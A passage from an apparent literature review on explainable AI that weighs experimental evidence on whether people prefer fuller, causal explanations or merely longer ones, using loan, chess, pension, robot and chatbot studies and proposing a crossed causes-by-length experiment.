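| 2 | over 80% | about 50% |
| 3 | over 80%, slightly below two features | about 60% |

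Liedeker and colleagues also ranked the combinations of explanation type and length by complexity. The least and most complex ones did worst. Fewer than 70% of people found them understandable, and fewer than 50% found them detailed enough. The researchers conclude that the "sweet spot" is medium complexity.

The evidence that one reason is too few is much stronger than the evidence that three are too many. Satisfaction with the level of detail was still rising at three features, and understandability fell only slightly from two to three. The statistical test shows that the three lengths differ, but not that two is better than three. Plain explanations became steadily more understandable as they gained features, counterfactuals stayed about the same, and only the complex counterfactuals got worse. Those used an awkward template, with "even if" followed by "but", so each added feature could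 have made them more confusing regardless of the ideal number of reasons.

The preliminary figures are also hard to reconcile. When Liedeker and colleagues group the explanations by length alone, they find that over 80% of people understood those with two features. When they group them by both type and length, only about 75% understood even the clearest combinations.

"Complexity" can also cover two qualities that designers can vary separately. Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022), in *Is More Always Better?*, describe a 2013 study in which Kulesza and colleagues distinguished soundness from completeness. A sound explanation contains nothing but the truth about how a system works, and a complete one contains the whole truth. If a bank told Mark that its model simply adds up points, when it actually combines hundreds of decision trees, the explanation would be unsound. If the bank accurately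 described one tree but left out the others, the explanation would be sound but incomplete.

Kulesza and colleagues found that people given more complete explanations understood the system better and were more likely to think the explanations were worth the effort of reading. When soundness was very low, people found the explanations more demanding and lost trust in them. A designer who simplifies an explanation by making it less accurate may therefore make it harder to follow. Kulesza and colleagues later advised designers to be sound and complete without overwhelming people, but this advice does not specify how much explanation is too much.

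### Readers who want different amounts

Chatti and colleagues tested whether the best level of detail depends on the reader. Their system recommended tweets to 31 researchers and students based on their publications, and explained each recommendation at three levels of detail. The basic explanation highlighted the matching interest and gave a similarity score. The intermediate explanation showed a grid comparing the person's interests with keywords from the tweet. The advanced explanation showed the algorithm's steps. Participants rated all three on seven qualities, including trust, efficiency and satisfaction, and filled in questionnaires about six personal characteristics.

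Some of the characteristics seemed to matter:

- People who enjoy demanding mental work were least satisfied with the advanced explanation.
- People used to reading charts trusted the intermediate explanation most, while for others trust rose with each level of detail.
- People less inclined to try new technology found the advanced explanation the least efficient and effective.
- People who knew about AI and recommender systems found the basic and intermediate explanations more efficient than other people did.

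The participants' comments suggest why the first result is the opposite of what one would expect. The advanced explanation used made-up example values instead of the person's own data, it was the same for every tweet, and some of its text was too small to read. Of the 15 comments criticising it, 12 came from people who enjoy mental work. These people seem to have wanted more detail and been disappointed by what they got, so their low ratings do not show that they preferred less detail.

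Any one of the six significant interactions could also easily be a fluke. Six characteristics and seven qualities make 42 possible interactions with the level of detail, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of these would be significant by chance alone. The six had *p*-values between 0.030 and 0.048, and the paper mentions no correction for the number of tests. The sample of 31 people is small to divide into high and low groups.

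The comments also suggest that the same person wants different amounts of explanation at different times. Of the 26 people who commented on having several levels, 23 found the choice helpful. One said that more detail would be interesting when something goes wrong. A bank could give Mark a short explanation with the option to see more.

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) reports a much larger survey, conducted in 2022 with 698 people in the United States. It measured age, sex, education and decision-making style, such as whether a person reasons carefully or puts decisions off. People with more education found the most thorough explanations easier to understand. Most of the other links reported between traits and preferences are indirect and weak. For example, younger people tended to have a more avoidant decision-making style (a coefficient of 0.14, where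 0 means no link), and people with that style tended to feel less able to make sense of the decision (−0.11). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.015, which is too small to guide a designer.

### The decision and the moment

The kind of decision mattered more in this survey. Each participant imagined receiving one of six AI outputs: a refused loan, a good or bad medical result, a late arrival time from a driving app, or a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. They then ranked six explanations. The "complete" one listed all the causes. The other five were a counterfactual and four comparisons: one with someone who got the opposite result, one with the participant's own past, and two with people who got the same result.

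Across all six decisions together, the complete explanation came first for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness, trust and overall preference, but people rated it poorly for how easily they could pick out the important information. Two comparisons did about as well as the complete explanation: one with the driver's usual journey, for the late arrival, and one with a healthier person, for the bad medical result.

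The loan refusal was the exception. The most popular explanations there were the counterfactual, which described the employment and income that would have secured the loan, and the comparison with a successful applicant. Participants saw the refusal as a high-stakes decision and were more motivated to look into it than people who got film recommendations. Yet they favoured the complete explanation, which gave every cause, less than participants in any other scenario did. The communicative account can explain this and the similar result in Kenny and Huang's study, because a refused applicant needs to know what to change.

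Time pressure might also favour brevity. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six puzzling scenes in automated homes and offices, such as a speaker playing unexpectedly. Participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. Neither type of explanation was the overall favourite. People preferred causal explanations when time was short, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the system was doing.

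These explanations don't show that people in a hurry want less. In the scene with the speaker, the causal explanation gives two causes in 21 words (no meeting is going on, and the social room is not empty), while the counterfactual gives one altered condition in 16. This was one of the scenes in which people especially favoured the causal explanation, although it was longer and gave more causes. They may have found it easier to follow. Participants rated the language of causal explanations at 4.24 out of 5 and that of counterfactuals at 2.94, but rated their content almost equally (3.53 and 3.65). Trapp and colleagues tested few people, recruited through personal contacts, so the effect of time pressure is tentative even as a finding about the type of explanation people prefer.

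### Predictions made in advance

The view that the right amount of explanation depends on circumstances risks being able to fit any result after the fact, which would leave it unable to predict any. Blom and colleagues found that readers of a blizzard forecast wanted the general rule added, and people in the meeting-schedule study preferred two reasons to four. A supporter of complexity matching could say that weather is complex and calendars are simple. If the results had been reversed, they could have said that a meeting involves several people with conflicting wishes, while a forecast needs only four conditions. Neither group of researchers measured how complex the event seemed to participants, so these studies cannot show whether complexity explains the difference.

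To test this view, researchers have to say which circumstance matters, and whether it calls for more or less explanation, before they collect the data. Lim and Oppenheimer did this for complex events, with mixed results, as described above. The clearest test with an AI system compares reading an explanation with hearing it. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) registered five predictions before running their main study. They reasoned that readers can skip and go back while listeners have to keep up, so length should be a greater burden in speech.

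Their system answered factual questions from Wikipedia and was right half the time. Participants, 75 in each of seven conditions, decided whether to accept or reject each of 40 answers. Some heard a single sentence of evidence, which took about 15 seconds, and others heard the whole passage, which took 30 to 40 seconds. The table shows how often participants correctly accepted or rejected an answer.

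| Evidence | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

As González and colleagues had predicted, listeners did better with the sentence than with the passage, and people did better reading the passage than hearing it. Readers did slightly better with the passage than with the sentence, but the difference was not significant.

People's opinions of the length changed in the same direction. Over 85% of those who read the passage thought it was the right length, but nearly 65% of those who heard the same words thought it too long. Only the medium can account for the difference. The question-answering system is old, but better models do not remove the limits on what a listener can take in.

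González and colleagues wrote summaries that packed the main points of the passage into a text as long as the single sentence. They expected people who heard these summaries to do better than people who heard only how confident the system was, but the difference (71.3% against 68.1%) was not significant. Listeners called the summaries long more often than they did the single sentences, although both took the same time to hear, so how densely information is packed seems to affect how long an explanation feels.

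A recent study of a robot guide dog shows how a prediction that more is better can turn into a finding that a moderate amount is best. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, had 12 people follow the robot along a hallway while a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced spoken comments. Two participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. Everyone tried three conditions:

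| Information given to the model | Time between comments | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and planned route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles over a longer period and planned route | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

Young and colleagues predicted that both conditions with the route would score higher than the one without. Only the middle condition did. Its lead over the condition without the route was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but its lead over the third condition was. Participants thus gave some sign of liking the added information, but rated the robot lower when the comments came 30 times a minute instead of 20.

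The study does not show that people prefer explanations of moderate length. The researchers told the model to keep comments to eight words or fewer in every condition, so the comments differed in content and frequency. The third condition also changed two things at once, the pace and the period over which the robot collected information about obstacles. In both conditions that included the route, the robot sometimes announced turns that did not exist, which may have lowered the ratings for those conditions.

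The sighted participants complained of too many comments in the fastest condition, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not. Young and colleagues suggest that people who cannot see an unfamiliar place may need the frequent updates. Because nobody had predicted this difference and one group had only two people, it is a hypothesis to test in a larger study of blind users.

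## Is it the causal content or the extra words?

An elaborated explanation is nearly always longer than a bare one, so people may prefer it for its length rather than its causal content. A longer answer can suggest that the writer took trouble over it or knew the subject well. Mark might prefer the sentence about his credit score for either reason, without caring about the score. The loan studies by Aryal and Keane cannot rule this out. Neither can the forum answers that Zemla and colleagues collected, because the longer answers also tended to have more causes.

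Researchers can test whether people like the causal content or the extra words by adding text that contains no causes. If people like length, or the effort and expertise it suggests, they should rate the padded explanation above the bare one, but if they like causes, the padding should leave them indifferent or annoy them. Studies have tried several kinds of filler, including true but irrelevant details, talk about the brain, and reasons that give no information.

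### True details that explain nothing

Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues (2017), in *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation*, wrote two mock newspaper reports, one about a landslide and one about a poor strawberry harvest. For each report, 61 people rated three explanations on sliders from "poor" to "excellent". The landslide explanations were:

- an abstract one, which blamed fine sandy soil, sparse vegetation and a steep slope
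- a concrete one, which gave the same causes as figures (particles 2/64 of an inch across, vegetation on 13% of the hill, a slope of 37 degrees)
- an irrelevant one, which repeated the figures and added that the hill was five miles north of a lilac festival, the soil was light brown and the plants were not edible

The concrete and irrelevant explanations got similar ratings, both significantly higher than the abstract one's. The harvest explanations showed the same pattern. Participants gave the added details very low ratings as causes, so they knew these details played no causal role, but they did not rate the explanation lower for including them.

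The irrelevant explanation did better than the abstract one, even though the abstract one gave every cause. This doesn't show that the extra words helped, because the irrelevant explanation also included the figures, which had already done better than the abstract wording on their own. Comparing the irrelevant explanation with the concrete one isolates the effect of the extra words. For the landslide, the irrelevant explanation was 16 words longer than the concrete one but did no better.

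Bechlivanidis and colleagues then ran four experiments with shorter explanations of everyday events, 12 in each. In one event, Michael has a road accident after drinking eight vodka shots and three glasses of gin and tonic. The irrelevant version added that he drank them at Joe's bar, and the abstract version replaced the list of drinks with "an excessive amount of alcohol".

| What the more detailed version had | People | Plainer version | More detailed version |
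|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant detail (first set of events) | 61 | 76.23 | 69.65 |
| An irrelevant detail (second set) | 44 | 74.66 | 73.71 |
| Exact facts in place of a general description (first set) | 60 | 67.26 | 77.07 |
| Obscure terms in place of a general description (second set) | 36 | 82.50 | 68.18 |

An irrelevant detail lowered the average rating in the first set of events and made no significant difference in the second. The researchers tested irrelevant details four times, including in the two newspaper reports, and the details never raised the ratings. If people generally liked longer text, the ratings should have risen in at least one of those tests.

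The last row of the table is evidence that causal content matters. For a warehouse fire, one of the 12 events, the concrete explanation cited ethyl chloride and the abstract one cited a highly flammable material. Most people do not know that ethyl chloride burns easily, so the concrete version named the cause without conveying the property that made it one. People preferred the abstract explanation in 11 of the 12 events. The two versions were about equally long, so length cannot account for the result.

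Apparent expertise cannot explain the preference either. Bechlivanidis and colleagues suggest that people may like concrete details because they make the writer seem knowledgeable or truthful. But people preferred being told that a chemical was flammable to being told its name, even though someone who can name it seems to know more. The researchers also suggest that details help readers picture an event or understand other things about it. For example, being near a hospital doesn't explain why an accident happened, but would explain why the ambulance came quickly.

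The reasons in the loan studies, such as "because your Age is 57", resemble the ethyl chloride explanation. If the result holds for loans, customers should prefer a clause that explains why the figure matters to the bank, such as "because you will retire before the loan ends", even if it is no longer than the original. But only 36 people took part in that experiment, and none of the events involved an AI system.

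### Irrelevant neuroscience and padding

Much of the psychological research on filler uses sentences about the brain. One example involves the "curse of knowledge", which is people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. A good explanation is that people have trouble seeing things from another person's point of view. A bad one is that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues reported that non-experts found such explanations more satisfying when they included an irrelevant sentence about brain scans and the frontal lobe. This was especially true of the bad explanations. But the versions with neuroscience were always longer.

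In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) therefore varied length and neuroscience separately. They lengthened the explanations that lacked neuroscience by adding superfluous remarks about psychology, and cut the ones with neuroscience to the length of the original plain versions. 204 students and 177 online workers rated explanations of four phenomena from −3 to +3. Each person saw explanations of only one length, either all with neuroscience or all without it.

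| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Short and long | 0.12 and 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Without and with irrelevant neuroscience | 0.11 and 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Circular restatement and real reason | −0.13 and 0.58 | 0.71 |

This is good evidence that extra words can raise ratings by themselves. Length and neuroscience each made explanations more satisfying, and neither effect depended on the other. But a real reason raised ratings about three times as much as either of them. The effect of length was significant for only one of the four phenomena when each was analyzed separately, and it came from the women in the sample, who rated long explanations at 0.38 and short ones at −0.03. Men's ratings hardly differed (0.27 and 0.33). Weisberg and colleagues had not expected this difference between women and men and could not explain it.

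Extra words do not always raise an explanation's ratings. In work by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, described in the same paper, superfluous neuroscience raised ratings but superfluous social psychology did not. Weisberg and colleagues see a problem with such comparisons, because readers may find the filler irrelevant and their annoyance could cancel any benefit of the added length. They therefore shortened the neuroscience explanations as well as lengthening the others.

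The effect of adding neuroscience to an explanation does not seem to come from technical vocabulary. In another of their studies, with 159 people, simple references to the brain had as much effect as jargon.

The reader's knowledge matters more. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people with different levels of education. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, and it lowered experts' ratings of bad explanations. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with about 13,800 participants, that found a mild effect among laypeople.

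They had previously used the curse of knowledge in a lecture course, where 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation between 2008 and 2022. On a scale from −2 to 2, the good explanation averaged 0.83 by itself and 0.28 with the sentence about brain scans, so students rated the longer version lower even though it gave the same real reason. The students rated explanations of only one phenomenon, and the ratings varied a lot from year to year.

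Most bank customers know little about lending models, so they are closer to the laypeople than to the experts. An irrelevant remark about how the model works might well impress Mark, even though it would irritate someone who builds such models. Testing a length-matched control only on XAI researchers could therefore lead us to underestimate how much filler appeals to people in general.

### Reasons that give no information

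Langer and colleagues introduced the idea of placebic explanations in a 1978 study of how people respond to requests. As Shymanski recounts, people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences, and Langer and colleagues proposed that people consider the content of a reason carefully only when something prompts them to. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) cites this work as evidence that people prefer longer explanations, but it is weak evidence for that preference because someone can go along with a request without liking the reason for it.

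In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations in a prototype app that recommended healthy food. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that they raised trust in the app about as much as real explanations did, but the study was small.

Shymanski and colleagues tested the idea with an AI agent that taught chess tactics. After a wrong move, some learners got the recommended move with a placebic message, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew because the agent recommended only the best move. Others got an informative message, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction.

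A later experiment by Shymanski and his colleagues concerned the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. They split 189 people equally into groups that received informative explanations, placebic explanations or none. People in the informative group might read that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase their monthly payments. For the same case, the placebic group read that "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". In the three such pairs that the paper prints, the informative texts are 16, 19 and 45 words long and the placebic texts are 14, 33 and 53, so the placebic texts can serve as rough controls for length.

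Satisfaction with the agent was statistically equivalent in the two groups, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. This is weak evidence that causal content makes no difference to satisfaction with explanations, because only one of the three statements behind the score was about the explanations. The other two were about enjoying the agent and the collaboration. Three further statements were about whether the explanations had helped participants understand the scenarios, and the informative group scored somewhat higher on these. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.091), but the scores were not statistically equivalent either.

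The experiment also gives little support to the idea that people like extra words regardless of their content. All three groups rated their satisfaction with the practice session, and the placebic group's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the group without explanations (*p* = 0.61). However, the ratings were about how well the session had prepared people for a test, so they might not reflect a simple liking for being given a reason.

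In one study, people reacted to the presence of a reason and mostly ignored its content, but some reacted badly. In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) showed about 225 people blurred photographs that an AI system had supposedly identified. One group read only the label, such as "This is a trophy". A second group read the label and a placebic reason, "because it looks like a trophy". A third read the label and a meaningful reason, which described the trophy's gold-coloured cup and white base. Everyone rated how far they agreed with each label.

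People prone to anxiety and other unpleasant emotions agreed more when they read only the label than when they also read a reason, and so did people who were less comfortable with technology. Whether the reason was meaningful or placebic made little difference. The estimated effect of proneness to unpleasant emotions on agreement was 0.13 lower with meaningful reasons, and 0.15 lower with placebic ones, than in the group without reasons.

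Pias and colleagues conclude that such people prefer little or no explanation, but agreeing that a blurred object is a trophy is different from preferring one explanation of it to another. A meaningful reason could even lower agreement by giving readers something to check, since they may look for the white base and not see it. The study does show that extra text does not make every reader more favourable.

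### Longer answers from language models

Language models can easily produce long answers, so length is no longer a sign of effort, but people may still respond to it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate how likely it was that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o were correct. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Some answers came with only a statement of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" (median length 9 words). Others came with a short explanation (24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words).

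Steyvers and colleagues found that people had more confidence in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more still in answers with long ones. People did not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability by the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would produce 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

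The extra words themselves may not have raised confidence, because the short explanations also had less content. The researchers had prompted the models to use as few words as possible. One question was about what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. In a short explanation, GPT-3.5 wrote that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false. In the long one, it wrote that the carts move together because they are stuck, and that their different masses rule out some of the other answers. Readers therefore had a good reason, apart from length, to trust the long explanation more.

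But most participants could not judge the content well. On the multiple-choice questions, their own answers were about as accurate as the model's, and when they chose a different answer from the model, they usually did worse. People who cannot check the reasons themselves may take the number of reasons as a sign of quality.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) included a placebic control, which the earlier experiment lacked. They used a language model to explain forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, and the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stood in for human readers. They concluded that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. However, they note that models used as judges have a documented bias towards longer text. The effect was also inconsistent. In one experiment, adding an explanation to the figures it described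 raised confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which was not significant. Running the same control with people would be worthwhile.

A liking for length also causes trouble in rankings of chatbots, which often depend on votes between two answers to the same question. If voters favour longer answers, a company can improve its position by making its chatbot wordier. Length-controlled scoring is a statistical correction for this. In a simple version, the probability *P* that answer A beats answer B depends on their quality, *q*, and their length, *L*:

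log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = (*q*_A − *q*_B) + γ × (*L*_A − *L*_B).

The analyst estimates γ, the strength of the preference for length, from a large number of votes, then sets the length difference to zero to predict the result if both answers were equally long. Suppose that chatbot A wins 65% of its votes against B with answers that are 150 words longer, and that γ is 0.4 per hundred words. The left side of the equation is 0.62. Length accounts for 0.60 of that, so A's corrected share is only about 50%.

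The correction is fair if the extra words are padding. But if people preferred the longer answers partly because they contained more useful facts, γ will include some of the value of those facts, and the correction will remove it. In Mark's case, it could make the bank's mention of his credit score appear to have no value just because it added seven words.

### When length is part of the treatment

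For this reason, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) chose not to adjust their main results for length in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*. Their 529 participants each chose one of four recommended instant coffees or hotels, two of which had a sustainability feature such as recyclable packaging. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an explanation for each product. One group read only how the products matched their preferences. For the sustainable products, the other groups also read a plain statement of the feature, a description of its benefits, or a claim that many other customers had chosen the product for it.

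| Explanation | Average words | Chose a sustainable product | "Helped me choose", compared with preferences only (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 34.1 | 51% | – |
| With a plain statement | 29.0 | 54% | +0.47 |
| With benefits | 37.2 | 69% | +0.50 |
| With other customers' choices | 36.7 | 67% | +0.40 |

The explanations that changed people's choices were also the longest. Halimeh and colleagues reply that describing a benefit takes more words than naming a feature. The extra length results from the treatment, so adjusting for it would remove part of what they were testing.

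A little algebra shows when this argument holds. Let *c* be the effect of the added content, *w* the number of words needed to express it, and *l* the effect of each extra word. If the two effects simply add up, then

total effect = *c* + *l* × *w*.

A bank deciding whether to mention credit scores in its explanations needs to know how customers will react to the causal content and the extra words together. It cannot mention the scores without adding words, so an estimate of the content's effect alone would not help it decide. Halimeh and colleagues are right about practical questions like this one.

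Whether people want causes is a different question, which depends on *c* alone. If *c* were zero, the bank could get the same response with seven words on any subject. The argument also applies only to the words needed to state the content. If one writer takes 30 words to give a reason that another gives in 12, the extra 18 are not part of the reason, and a researcher can fairly ask what they contributed.

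Halimeh and colleagues checked whether length predicted choice among people who read about sustainability. The difference in length between the explanations for the sustainable products and those for the other products did not significantly predict which kind of product people chose (odds ratio 1.24, where 1 means no effect; 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.84).

They add that even 1.84 is smaller than the effects of the two longer kinds of explanation. This holds in comparisons with the preferences-only group, where the odds ratios were 2.39 for benefits and 1.89 for other customers' choices. But the plain statements were the shortest texts, so length is most likely to matter in comparisons with them. There, the odds ratio for other customers' choices was 1.75, which is below 1.84, so length might explain it. It is also unclear how many extra words the figure of 1.24 refers to.

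The last column of the table is more informative about explanations. Texts with a plain statement were about five words shorter than those about preferences alone, yet people found them more helpful. Adding another eight words to describe the benefits made almost no difference. Content seems to have mattered more than length here. However, in every group that read about sustainability, the sustainable products also carried a badge, which may have helped people choose.

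### Crossing causes with length

To separate the effect of causes from that of length, a new experiment would have to vary them independently, as Weisberg and colleagues did with neuroscience and length. For Mark's loan, that takes four explanations:

| | 13 words | 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| **No added cause** | Even if you had asked for $65,000, you would have got the loan. | Even if you had asked for $65,000, you would have got the loan, because the system has assessed your application. |
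| **Added cause** | Your fair credit score would have got you the loan even at $65,000. | Even if you had asked for $65,000, you would have got the loan, because you have a fair credit score. |

Studies of "even if" feedback have lacked a short explanation with a cause. It is exactly as long as the bare explanation, so if people prefer it, they are not responding to extra words. Comparing it with the long explanation in the same row shows how much people like length when the cause stays the same. Neither version contains filler, so annoyance at filler can't affect that comparison.

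Suppose the average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.0 and 4.3 in the top row, and 4.8 and 5.1 in the bottom row. Adding the cause would raise the average rating by 0.8 points at either length, and adding seven words would raise it by 0.3 points with or without the cause. The elaborated explanation adds both, so it would score 1.1 points above the bare one. But if the placebic version scored below the bare one while the long causal version scored above the short one, people would like extra words only when the explanation gave a cause.

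Two more 20-word explanations would help to identify what people like about length, if they like it:

- "Even if you had asked for $65,000 when you visited our branch last week, you would have got the loan." This adds a true but irrelevant detail, as in the landslide experiment, and avoids the evasive tone of the placebic version.
- "Even if you had asked for $65,000, you would have got the loan, because your file satisfies tier-three underwriting criteria." This sounds expert but hides what the bank liked about Mark, much as "ethyl chloride" hid the danger of fire.

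If people liked the version with jargon as much as the one with the credit score, apparent expertise would explain the preference better than causal content. If they liked it no more than the version with the branch visit, apparent expertise would matter little.

The experiment would have to be large. In Weisberg and colleagues' study, length changed ratings by 0.22 points, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8. With one rating from each person, an experiment would need about 1,000 people reading long explanations and another 1,000 reading short ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. A difference of 0.71, like the one between a real reason and a circular one, would need fewer than 100 people in each group. Collecting several ratings per person would reduce these numbers, though not in proportion. A study with 15 participants would probably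 miss a mild preference for length, even though it could detect a strong preference for causes.

The loan decisions should vary as well. Researchers could write the four versions for several dozen of them, both approvals and refusals, and check with a separate group of readers that the short causal versions are as clear as the long ones. Without that check, a low rating for "Your fair credit score would have got you the loan even at $65,000" might mean only that people found the sentence awkward.

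## Does the way of asking decide the answer?

The answer depends partly on how people are asked. People who compare two explanations side by side can judge them differently from people who rate only one, and asking which is most useful can lead to a different choice from asking which is easier to understand. Winikoff's study of software agents shows the first difference well because he collected both comparisons and individual ratings of the same explanations.

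### The same explanations, compared and rated alone

Participants judged three actions by the pancake-making robot and three by the search-and-rescue drone. The table shows which version they preferred in the side-by-side comparison at the end of the survey. The short version is the contrastive one.

| Action | Reasons in the full version | Reasons in the short version | Preferred side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
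| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | 1 (the ingredients were at home) | Short |
| Robot mixed the ingredients by hand | 3 | 1 (it had no mixer) | Short |
| Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | 4 | 1 (it had a spatula) | Full |
| Drone flew towards a charging station | 4 | 1 (it was not at the station) | Full |
| Drone gave supplies to a first responder | 7 | 3 (it was there, held the supplies and had not delivered them) | Neither |
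| Drone flew towards the depot | 7 | 2 (it was not at the depot and had no supplies) | Neither |

The four preferences remain statistically significant after a strict correction for running six tests. In the last case, people were divided, with a different cluster favouring each version.

The short explanation did better than the full one when it left out two or four reasons and worse when it left out three, so the number of missing reasons does not explain this pattern. Which reasons it left out seems to matter more. The full explanation for fetching the ingredients added the obvious points that the robot had not collected them and wanted to collect everything it needed. The short explanation for flipping the pancake left out that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that it explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, which participants were not asking.

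The same thing may have happened with the charging station. The drone had agreed to guide a responder, so people would probably wonder why it flew off to charge. It left because its battery was low, but the short explanation gave only the reason it had not started charging yet. In both cases, the description of the situation had already mentioned the missing fact, so participants apparently wanted an explanation to state the main reason even when they knew it.

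The separate ratings came from about 35 people who had read only full explanations during the survey and about 35 who had read only short ones. The two groups' ratings of quality and level of detail did not differ significantly for any of the six actions. Even for the charging station, where the side-by-side preference was strongest (*p* < 0.00001), the separate ratings showed no sign of a difference (*p* = 0.79 for quality and 0.95 for detail).

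This does not show that the versions were equally good when read alone. A study with two groups of 35 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, while one in which 104 people each compare both versions has the same chance of detecting a preference of just over a quarter of a standard deviation. The quality score also averaged seven statements from the explanation satisfaction scale, including one about whether the explanation tells people how to use the system, which neither version explained. If the full version scored higher on completeness but lower on another statement, the average would hide both differences.

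The test for level of detail has another weakness. Winikoff expected more people to call the short version "about right". If he ranked the answers from "too little" to "too much", as his choice of test suggests, the two complaints could cancel each other out. Comparing the shares who answered "about right" would avoid this.

Trust did differ, and people who had read the short explanations trusted both the robot and the drone significantly more than people who had read the full ones. The short group's median trust scores were 3.5 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. The full group's medians were 3.0 and 3.17, but the paper is inconsistent about which score belongs to which system. People who had read no explanation were in between (3.33 and 3.5) and did not differ significantly from either group.

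Both results can be right, because the quality questions were about the explanation and the trust questions were about the system. Winikoff also measured trust after participants had read three explanations from the same system, and small irritations might have added up by then. He excluded 27 people whose answers to his short and long trust questions disagreed, which probably made the trust scores less noisy than the quality scores. He does not report how many came from each group.

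Participants also said whether the system had done what it should. For the spatula and the charging station, people who had read no explanation were surer that it had than people who had read the full one. These are the two actions for which participants preferred the full version when they compared explanations side by side. People can therefore prefer an explanation that leaves readers less confident than no explanation would. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations lower confidence. A list of reasons also gives readers more to question. The drone cited its goal of supporting search-and-rescue operations as a reason for flying to the charging station, and someone who had accepted the action might then wonder about the responder it had agreed to guide.

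### What people notice when they see both versions

Psychologists call these two methods joint evaluation and separate evaluation, and have found that preferences can reverse between them. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee, people said how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among people who saw only one, offers were higher for the smaller one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without a comparison, but a torn cover is easy to judge on its own.

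Readers can judge an explanation's completeness more easily with another version beside it, but they notice an awkward sentence without a comparison. Side-by-side viewing should therefore help a fuller explanation most when it is more awkwardly written than the bare one.

But seeing both versions can also make padding easier to notice. The robot's remarks about wanting to collect everything it needs are plainly unnecessary when read next to "I did this because all the ingredients are at home". This would explain why Winikoff's participants had clear preferences in both directions.

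People can favor fuller explanations without seeing both versions. In the 2017 experiment by Zemla and colleagues, each person read only one answer to each question, and the answers that combined the causes got higher average ratings. But seeing the versions side by side may exaggerate the preference. The 69% and 80% in the loan study by Aryal and Keane came from people who could see 32 times in a row which reason was missing. A customer who receives one letter from a bank can't see what it leaves out, unless a friend like Mary has received the fuller version.

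Winikoff's data could also show whether people get used to one style. If earlier reading makes no difference, the groups that had read full explanations, short ones and none should have had similar preferences at the end. He reports the three groups' preferences together, so it is unclear whether they differed.

### What each question rewards

The wording of a question tells participants what to look for. The studies that found the clearest preferences asked quite different questions.

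| Question or statement | What it rewards | Version that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Which is the most useful as feedback to the customer? (Aryal and Keane) | Information the customer could use | Fuller |
| Which is easier to understand? (Rachmut and colleagues) | Less to work through | Shorter |
| It has sufficient detail; it seems complete (Blom and colleagues) | Nothing missing | Fuller, even when it only added repetition |
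| Which do you prefer? (Winikoff) | Whatever the participant cares about | Each in two of six cases |

These studies also used different explanations, so the table cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from how the questions were worded. The best evidence comes from a comparison within one study, where Blom and colleagues' repetitive proof scored higher on detail and completeness but slightly lower on satisfaction. Answering one question may also influence the answer to the next. Rachmut and colleagues asked people which explanation of the meeting schedule was easier to understand and then which one they would give to others. In one group, 41 of 64 people chose the shorter version both times.

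Domnich and colleagues measured how closely such qualities track satisfaction. After excluding ten participants, they estimated overall satisfaction from each person's ratings of the seven other qualities:

satisfaction ≈ 0.18 + 0.36 × feasibility + 0.36 × trust + 0.17 × completeness + 0.08 × complexity + 0.07 × consistency + 0.02 × fairness − 0.07 × understandability.

Feasibility here means that the suggested changes are realistic, and trust means believing they would produce the desired outcome. Together the seven ratings account for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction.

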